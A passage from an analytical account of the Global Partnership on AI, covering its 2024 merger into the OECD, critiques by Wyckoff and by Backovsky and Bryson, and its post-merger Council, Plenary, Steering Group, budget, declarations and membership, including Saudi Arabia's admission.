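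The officials had made the same substitution in March, when they asked that any merger "retain the identity and brand of GPAI" and left out the word "independent". Under GPAI's concept note, the partnership would follow the OECD's rules of procedure, and its budget would form part of the OECD's, so it would hardly be independent in the ordinary sense. But GPAI had never run its own administration, so the loss was smaller than the wording of December 2023 suggests. The members mainly gave up the chance to move the secretariat elsewhere.

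Equality mattered most to the six members outside the OECD: Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. They had been six of GPAI's 28 countries, but became six of 44 when the merger brought in 16 OECD countries that had never joined GPAI. Consensus partly makes up for their smaller share, because any one of them can now block a decision, which took ten members under the old rules.

Few people seem to have objected to the merger in public. The clearest sign of unease came during drafting, when the unnamed member who asked for changes after 7 June wanted clearer wording on equal footing and on who would oversee the budget. The final version rules out "distinctions or disparities between members" in any part of the partnership's work. It also records that the OECD was arranging for citizens of every member to be eligible for secretariat jobs. The other late dispute concerned the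 support centres, which each secured a seat on the new Steering Group.

### The Brookings critique

Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (2024), published two months after the merger, gives the fullest account of what had gone wrong. In it, Andrew Wyckoff calls GPAI the right idea at the right time, but says the founders' political ambition ran ahead of their administrative planning.

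Wyckoff had first-hand knowledge of the subject, but he wasn't neutral, because he was recommending that GPAI join a body he had helped to build. He ran the OECD's directorate for science, technology and innovation until he retired in July 2023, according to the OECD's profile, *Andrew Wyckoff*. He also oversaw the development of its working party on AI, according to Brookings' *Andrew Wyckoff*.

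Wyckoff traces the structural problem to Canada and France's desire for an independent institution under their own leadership, modelled on the UN's climate panel. He writes that the first Trump administration disliked that association so much that the International Panel on AI had to change its name. The OECD was convenient for legal and administrative purposes, while the centres in Montreal and Paris organised the working groups and the assembly of experts, so two countries ran all the substantive work. Other members, and the OECD itself, had no clear way to contribute, and members came to feel that GPAI wasn't theirs. This account fits the early years well, but it fits less well after November 2022, when officials from all members gained the power to approve every project. Wyckoff doesn't discuss that reform.

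The same structure made GPAI hard to fund. A government can easily pay an international organisation, but it can rarely give money to another government's research centre. To attract members, the founders had also let them expect that contributions would be small, voluntary or in kind, and not everyone foresaw that the secretariat would need money at all. Wyckoff blames the resulting uncertainty for high staff turnover and a loss of early momentum. He estimates that a new international body needs at least $5 million to $7 million a year, guaranteed for five years. Members' shares could have brought GPAI's secretariat only about a third of the lower figure in 2024, not counting what the host countries spent on the centres.

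Wyckoff considers GPAI's unclear mission its most fundamental fault. The 2018 plan was for a body that would guide AI policy, and at the 2019 G7 summit France still spoke of a long-term role in "proposing guidelines". Experts joined believing they would make policy recommendations. The United States and some large European countries insisted from the start that policy belonged to governments meeting at places like the OECD and the European Commission, and that GPAI should produce practical tools. According to Wyckoff, this frustrated the experts and led to "a dearth of useful outputs". Meanwhile, the OECD's own network of experts helped it produce a definition of AI, a scheme for classifying AI systems and a way of tracking AI incidents, and this drew experts away from GPAI.

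The comparison is informative, but it is the weakest part of his evidence. He doesn't count GPAI's reports or examine whether any government used them, and he compares GPAI with the organisation he used to work for.

Wyckoff expected the merger to help with each of these problems. GPAI's projects would have a direct route into the OECD's policy recommendations, since the officials who draft them would attend the same meetings. The OECD's budget combines fixed dues with voluntary payments for particular projects, so it is stable and flexible. The OECD would gain six countries from outside its membership. With 44 countries, the partnership would be diverse enough to answer complaints about exclusivity and still small enough to act. Wyckoff credits Canada and France for this diversity, and calls the growth in membership GPAI's clearest success.

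He was probably right about the secretariat's budget. The merger did much less for the research, because the centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo still depend on their own governments. One state still can't easily pay another's institute, which is the obstacle he describes.

Wyckoff was writing mainly for the United Nations, which was about to discuss new institutions for AI. He argued that no single body would govern AI, and that a loose network of overlapping bodies acts faster and is harder for any one country to capture. He therefore advised the UN to bring existing groups together, to reuse a body with a good record before founding another, and not to sacrifice speed and competence for inclusiveness.

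### Other verdicts on GPAI's influence

Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology in Berlin whom Germany had nominated as one of GPAI's first experts, judged the partnership more harshly before the merger. In *Going Nuclear?*, an essay comparing the governance of AI with that of nuclear technology, she and Backovsky wrote that GPAI had been "continuously stifled by national interference". In their experience, most organisations bring experts together briefly and question them about a known problem. GPAI's experts had to find their own problems, had little contact with the governments that nominated them, and sat through the first two summits as "overqualified passive members of an audience". The Steering Committee then chose among their proposals without explaining how. Backovsky and Bryson also wrote that some of the work was excellent and that Japan improved matters in Tokyo.

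They also report that for at least three years the Steering Committee read the ban on developing norms so broadly that experts could not study AI governance at all. The committee can't have enforced this completely, because the experts suggested in their 2022 report that governments consider a framework for regulating AI. Still, the complaint supports Wyckoff's point that governments and experts had different ideas of what GPAI was for.

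They also recount that members at the Tokyo summit spent much of their time trying and failing to persuade one member to accept an application from "another important nascent democracy". The rules allowed a two-thirds majority to admit the applicant, but members apparently preferred not to outvote one another. If so, the move to consensus in 2024 changed less in practice than on paper.

The G7 leaders had put their own ministers in charge of the Hiroshima process, although Backovsky and Bryson write that the job had gone to GPAI. Their remedy was nearly the opposite of Wyckoff's. They wanted governments to turn GPAI into a central agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency, or build a new one, with technical staff and a secretariat protected from political pressure.

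Academic assessments add little evidence of their own. In *Global AI governance*, a survey of international efforts, Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) write that GPAI's members had made "little progress" towards agreeing on meaningful governance initiatives. They make this claim in one sentence, without further evidence, and judge GPAI by a task that its rules mostly excluded. Natorski repeats the diagnosis of French and Canadian dominance, an uncertain budget and an unclear mandate, but takes it from Wyckoff, so it isn't independent support.

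Member governments did not directly answer any of these criticisms and mostly described the merger as a gain. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources hoped to learn from both organisations' experts when making its own policy. The Government of Slovenia's *GPAI and OECD promote international efforts for trustworthy AI* (2024) describes GPAI's growth over four years into a forum for like-minded countries, and the work of Slovenian experts in its groups on responsible AI, data and innovation. The OECD (2024) promised a bridge between research and policymaking, which is close to what Wyckoff thought GPAI had lacked.

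Indian coverage presented the merger as an expansion. Firstpost's *US, France, Canada, UK, Korea, and others back India's bid* (2024) described an Indian plan to enlarge GPAI to nearly 44 countries and later to 65, and to make it "the global AI regulator". GPAI had no regulatory power, and it reached 44 countries immediately because the merger brought in the remaining OECD members. According to GPAI (2026), ministers "underlined the success of the integrated partnership" in February 2026, but most of them represented governments that had made the decision to merge.

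## How the Council, Plenary and Steering Group have worked since July 2024

Since the merger, GPAI has had a Council of ministers, a Plenary of officials and a Steering Group that prepares the Plenary's decisions. Their powers come from the June 2024 concept note, which GPAI published and ministers annexed to their New Delhi declaration that July. The Council is formally the most senior body, but the Plenary makes nearly all the decisions.

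### The three bodies

Officials from every member sit in the Plenary, which meets at least twice a year. They adopt the programme of work, agree on the budget, approve reports and choose the next year's chair or co-chairs, who lead all three bodies. Most of these powers used to belong to the Executive Council. The Plenary also decides on new members, which only ministers could do before.

Ministers kept a smaller role in the Council, where they give general direction and endorse what the Plenary has done, for example by welcoming a new member or launching a report. The members expected the Council to meet once a year and issue a statement or declaration each time, but they can change how often it meets. The regular budget doesn't cover these meetings and the chair normally pays, so a Council meeting depends on a government being willing to host it.

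The Steering Group was to meet about once a month between Plenaries to prepare agendas, projects and membership questions. It takes no decisions, but any of its members can propose a project. Its first members, who served for the rest of 2024, were the governments on GPAI's old Steering Committee and those that led the OECD's working party on AI. They included 15 countries and the European Union, and India and Serbia were the only countries from outside the OECD. The Plenary has chosen the members each year since. A seat is still worth having because the group sees proposals early and meets far more often than the Plenary does.

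| | November 2022 to July 2024 | Since July 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Ministers | Admitted members, approved themes | Give direction, endorse the Plenary's decisions |
| Officials | Executive Council, at least three meetings a year | Plenary, at least two meetings a year |
| Preparatory body | Steering Committee of six governments and six experts, with votes | Steering Group of governments, stakeholders and centres, without votes |
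| Contested decisions | Usually two-thirds of the votes | Consensus |
| Final approval of reports | The experts leading the project | The Plenary |
| Experts | Up to six per member, for three years | No fixed number or time limit |
| Annual payment | €54,000 per member | OECD core budget, plus €20,000 from members that don't contribute to it |

### Consensus, and the experts' lost votes

The Plenary decides by consensus, either at a meeting or by written procedure. A proposal passes if no member objects. This applies to decisions on the chairs, the work programme, new members and every report.

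Members outside the OECD have the same power to object as the others, except at the final stage of the budget. GPAI approves its own budget, which then becomes part of the overall budget that the OECD's members adopt. India, for example, can block a spending plan inside GPAI but has no say in adopting the OECD's overall budget.

The experts lost the six votes they had held on the old Steering Committee. The co-chairs of their working groups now attend the Plenary as observers, alongside representatives of business, trade unions, civil society and technical organisations. They can speak but cannot take part in decisions. They also sit on the Steering Group, which makes no decisions.

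The loss is smaller than it looks, because the Executive Council had already had the final say on projects and appointments since 2022. The experts also gained a place for their working groups in the meetings where officials discuss the work. Some experts had complained that they hardly ever met the governments that nominated them.

The expert community has become bigger and looser. It now combines GPAI's experts with the OECD's own network and, according to the OECD, has over 500 people. Members nominate experts, and the secretariat can invite others to fill gaps in region, discipline or gender.

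### Who approves a report

The merger changed how reports are written more than it changed how voting works. Experts no longer have the final say over their text. The secretariat used to stay out of the substance of reports. Under the concept note, it now drafts an outline with the relevant experts, takes it to the Steering Group and then the Plenary for comments, and then writes the full document in consultation with the experts. The Plenary must approve the document before it can appear with the GPAI and OECD logos.

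Any member can therefore keep GPAI's name off a report it dislikes. A reasonable argument for requiring members' approval is that officials who have approved a report have at least read it and may feel some duty to use it. The old reports were easy to ignore because they carried notices that they didn't necessarily reflect members' views. The drawback is that a report criticising what a member government does with AI now needs that government's consent. There seems to be no published record of a member blocking a report, but a member could get the same result quietly by asking for changes to a draft.

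The experts can bypass the Plenary by carrying out projects outside the official programme under a separate label, with its own logo and colours. They have to notify the members through the secretariat, and members then have three weeks to comment on the project and its use of the label. The concept note gives members no explicit veto over these projects and does not specify what happens if a member objects. The projects receive no money from the partnership's budget.

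In practice, the label has mostly served the three centres in Montreal, Paris and Tokyo, which have the staff and national funding to run their own projects. Each centre has a seat on the Steering Group and attends the Plenary as an observer. Members can also designate national AI institutes to join the expert community, and the centres can help these institutes adapt projects to particular regions.

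### Who pays now

In 2024, the secretariat could have received at most €1.57 million from members' equal shares. It can now count on money from the OECD's core budget and €20,000 a year from each of the eight non-OECD member countries, which together contribute €160,000.

The €160,000 and the older total are both incomplete, so they do not establish that GPAI's income has fallen by nine-tenths. The €160,000 excludes the core budget, which is the main source of money and for which the concept note gives no figure. It also excludes voluntary contributions, the cost of hosting the Council, everything that Canada, France and Japan spend on their centres, and any payment by the European Union, for which the concept note sets no separate rule. The older total covered only the secretariat and was based on everyone paying.

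The 22 OECD countries that already belonged to GPAI gained because they no longer pay a separate share, which would have come to about €1.19 million. They now fund the work through a budget to which 16 other countries also contribute. The six original members outside the OECD each pay €34,000 less than before. Members also expected to save money by no longer running two overlapping secretariats.

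### The Belgrade declaration

The new Plenary first met on 12 and 13 November 2024, and the Council met in Belgrade on 4 December. Serbia's science minister, Jelena Begović, chaired the two-and-a-half-hour Council session. The European Union and 36 of the 44 member countries had confirmed heads of delegation. New Zealand, a founding member, was among the eight countries that had not.

In the declaration (GPAI, 2024), ministers committed the partnership to further analysis and best practices on many subjects, including jobs, data protection, intellectual property, environmental impacts, sustainable agriculture, biotechnology and unequal access to AI. They hoped for more members from developing countries and promised to meet again in Bratislava. They also confirmed that the initiative's name was GPAI, "to remove any ongoing uncertainty" evidently left by the merger.

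In the Belgrade text, ministers said little about advanced AI. They took note of international discussions about the "rapid pace of AI development" and supported "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but did not mention generative AI or the most capable systems. Unlike the two New Delhi declarations, the text doesn't list specific dangers and refers only in general terms to identifying and mitigating risks.

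The summary record of the meeting, also from GPAI, offers a rare look at how members reach consensus. Someone suggested a reference to UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI. Begović replied that members were "not fully aligned" on including one, and kept to the text they had negotiated. The request was a small one, since the recommendation is not binding and UNESCO was a GPAI observer with a representative at the meeting. One delegation, unnamed in the record, stated in writing that it understood "gender" as the Rome Statute does. That treaty, which founded the International Criminal Court, defines the term by reference to two sexes.

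All delegations supported the final text, but one needed more time for approval at home. The Council agreed that the declaration would count as adopted once every delegation had finished its own procedures. It is dated 4 December, but the members did not formally adopt it that day.

### The Plenaries of 2025 and 2026

The best public accounts of the later Plenaries come from the GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center, whose head, Yuko Harayama, attended them. Members met in Paris from 10 to 12 June 2025 to review that year's work plan, according to its *Report on the Tokyo Center's Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025). They met there again from 12 to 14 November, when the secretariat presented its proposals for 2026. The centre counts the meeting of 9 to 11 June 2026 as the fifth Plenary, which implies that another took place between November 2025 and June 2026.

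All these accounts mention a project on agentic AI, meaning systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little human help, which the Tokyo centre runs jointly with the OECD secretariat. In June 2025 the two were still preparing to launch it. The GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Report on Participation in the 2025 Autumn GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2025) describes a workshop at the November Plenary where the centre presented a plan to collect examples of agents in practical use, and participants wanted it to cover more countries and subjects. In February 2026 Harayama updated ministers on which companies the centre would study. By June the centre had findings from its interviews to present, according to the GPAI Tokyo Centre's *Report on the Tokyo Centre's Participation in the GPAI Plenary Meeting* (2026).

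The project therefore took a year to get from preparation to first results. AI agents changed a great deal during that year, so this was slow for a study of them, though fairly quick for GPAI, whose earlier proposal on generative AI waited most of a year for approval.

Agentic AI is part of the official programme, while the centres' own work is listed separately as "GPAI-associated projects". In one of these, Student Communities, students investigate how people use AI in real settings. Another, on multilingual and multicultural AI, was planned for 2026. The Tokyo centre hosted a workshop in May 2025 that produced ideas for a multicultural AI consortium and for strengthening AI in emerging countries. These projects are modest and practical and unlikely to worry any government, so they have hardly tested the three-week comment period.

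The June 2026 meeting also included a session on investment. The OECD and GPAI were considering how to turn the OECD AI Principles into practical guidance for investors, according to Project Liberty Institute (2026), a participant that works with venture capital firms on responsible AI. Its speaker argued that managing risk alone would not attract investment, because investors also want to know which trustworthy AI products people will buy.

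### The Council meeting planned for Bratislava

Slovakia, co-chair for 2025 with Serbia, intended to host the next Council meeting on 25 and 26 November 2025. It described the plan to other EU governments in a note of 22 May, *Global Partnership on AI Summit* (Council of the European Union, 2025). The first day would cover what AI can do and the resources it requires, including computing power, energy and cooling. The second would cover investment, safety, agriculture and jobs, with presentations on GPAI's generative AI project and the OECD's monitor of AI incidents. Ministers would adopt a "Bratislava Declaration" welcoming recent reports and setting general directions for 2026.

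The Council probably did not meet there. The OECD's *GPAI Declarations* lists nothing after Belgrade. Cedefop, the EU's agency for vocational training, describes a Bratislava AI Forum from 24 to 26 November that consisted of a high-level summit on AI, a meeting of education ministers and an OECD forum on education and skills. Its account does not mention GPAI. When GPAI's ministers met in February 2026, their co-chairs referred to the Belgrade declaration and not to any later one. The high-level summit may still have included a GPAI session that was not publicly recorded. Neither Slovakia nor the OECD appears to have explained the change.

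More than fourteen months passed between the Belgrade meeting and the next recorded Council meeting, but work continued. Officials were already discussing the 2026 programme in Paris almost two weeks before ministers were due to meet in Bratislava to give directions for it. Even if the Council had met on schedule, it would have had little time to influence the programme.

### The Council in New Delhi, February 2026

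The Council met on 20 February 2026 during India's AI Impact Summit, with Josephine Teo of Singapore and Bae Kyunghoon of South Korea as co-chairs. According to the co-chairs' summary, published by GPAI, ministers and heads of delegation highlighted these projects for the future:

- tracking governments' AI policies more widely, and collecting live data on computing capacity and investment;
- making it easier for companies to report on how they follow the Hiroshima code of conduct, and getting more of them to do so;
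- continuing to analyse new developments such as agentic AI;
- adding open-source tools to the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI;
- writing a policy toolkit together with countries and organisations outside GPAI;
- studying how AI affects agriculture and other priority sectors.

Much of this continues work that the OECD was doing under its own name. India's priorities from 2023 remain, but in a weaker form. India had wanted fairer access to computing power, whereas GPAI will now measure how much of it exists. Agriculture, another of India's priorities, remains as a subject for study.

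In the summary, the co-chairs reported what participants "underscored", "commended" and "welcomed". Members did not negotiate and adopt it as a joint text, so it commits governments to even less than the earlier declarations did, and the co-chairs could leave out disagreements. A summary is also much easier to produce than a declaration, because no delegation has to clear each sentence with its government. The members had envisaged a statement or declaration at every annual meeting, but the Council has adopted only one since the merger took effect.

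The three centres also reported to ministers. The GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *Report on Participation in the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a side event four days earlier where students from the centres' projects presented work on AI, jobs and society.

### Malta, Saudi Arabia and the present membership

The Council welcomed Malta and Saudi Arabia as new members in New Delhi, but ministers did not make the decision to admit them there. On 13 February, a week before the meeting, Malta's Ministry for the Economy announced in *Malta joins the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI)* (2026) that GPAI had formally accepted the country's application. The Saudi announcement followed on 21 February.

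| Joined | Members |
|---|---|
| June 2020 (founders) | Australia, Canada, European Union, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States |
| December 2020 to November 2022 | Argentina, Belgium, Brazil, Czech Republic, Denmark, Ireland, Israel, Netherlands, Poland, Senegal, Serbia, Spain, Sweden, Türkiye |
| July 2024 (through the merger) | Austria, Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica, Estonia, Finland, Greece, Hungary, Iceland, Latvia, Lithuania, Luxembourg, Norway, Portugal, Slovakia, Switzerland |
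| February 2026 | Malta, Saudi Arabia |

Half of the 46 countries belong to the European Union, and Senegal is still the only African member. Some reports from February 2026, including IANS's *S. Korean science minister co-chairs global AI partnership meeting in India* (2026), give the number as 44, which was the total before Malta and Saudi Arabia joined.

To join, a country has to adhere to the OECD's Recommendation on AI, be able to nominate knowledgeable experts and pay the annual €20,000. It also has to show that it actively helps to advance responsible AI, "grounded in human rights", at home and abroad. The OECD says members must keep meeting these conditions after they join.

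Saudi Arabia met the first condition in June 2025, when it adhered to the Recommendation, according to Saudi Gazette's *In a boost with global standard, Saudi Arabia joins OECD Recommendation* (2025). Its admission is much harder to reconcile with the human-rights condition. Saudi Arabia is an absolute monarchy that holds no national elections and imprisons people for criticising the government online. It would have scored poorly on at least two of the indexes that GPAI's Steering Committee suggested in 2021 for judging applicants, those for democracy and political freedom.

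No member seems to have objected in public, and under the consensus rule none can have maintained an objection in the Plenary. GPAI hasn't published the Saudi application or its reasons for accepting it. Members could argue that the condition concerns a country's work on responsible AI and not its whole human-rights record, or that Saudi Arabia is better inside a partnership based on shared values than outside it. The co-chairs came close to the second argument when they wrote that expansion brings in a "diversity of national and regional perspectives". In *Saudi Arabia joins global AI alliance* (2026), carried by Arab News, the Saudi Press Agency said it expected membership to help the kingdom shape international AI standards and attract foreign investment.

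The first argument is weak because the condition explicitly covers what a country does at home. The second is a reason to drop the condition but doesn't suggest that Saudi Arabia met it. Enforcing the condition later would also be difficult because the concept note has no equivalent of the old procedure for reviewing and expelling a member. If expulsion now needs consensus, the country concerned might be able to block it.

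### The chairs for 2027 and the United States

The Plenary chooses the next year's chairs and Steering Group at its last meeting of the year, so it is due to choose those for 2027 in late 2026. The OECD has published neither the names of those chairs nor a date for the next Council meeting. It now describes the Council as meeting "regularly", whereas the plan in the concept note was for annual meetings.

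The United States sent a delegation to Belgrade in the last weeks of the Biden administration and is still on the OECD's list of members. The New Delhi summary does not attribute views to individual countries, so it does not show what the second Trump administration wants from GPAI. The first Trump administration joined only after narrowing the partnership's scope. Because GPAI decides by consensus, the United States could narrow it further by objecting to particular projects, without leaving.
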